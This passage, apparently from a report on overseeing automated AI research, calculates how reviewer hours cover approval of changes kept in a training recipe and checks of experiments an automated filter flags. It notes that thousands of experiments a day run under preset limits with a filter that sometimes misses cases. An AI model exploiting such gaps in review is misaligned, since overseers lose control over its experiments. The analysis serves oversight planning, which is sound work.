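The example program has enough reviewers to approve every kept change and also check the experiments that its filter flags. Spending an hour on each of the 90 kept changes and ten minutes on each of the 152 flagged experiments would take 115 of the 120 reviewer hours. At that 96% utilization, requests would wait a long time. Cutting the review of a kept change to 45 minutes would lower utilization to 77%. People would then approve everything that enters the training recipe, but about 2,850 experiments a day would still run with only approved limits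 and a filter that sometimes misses experiments it should flag.
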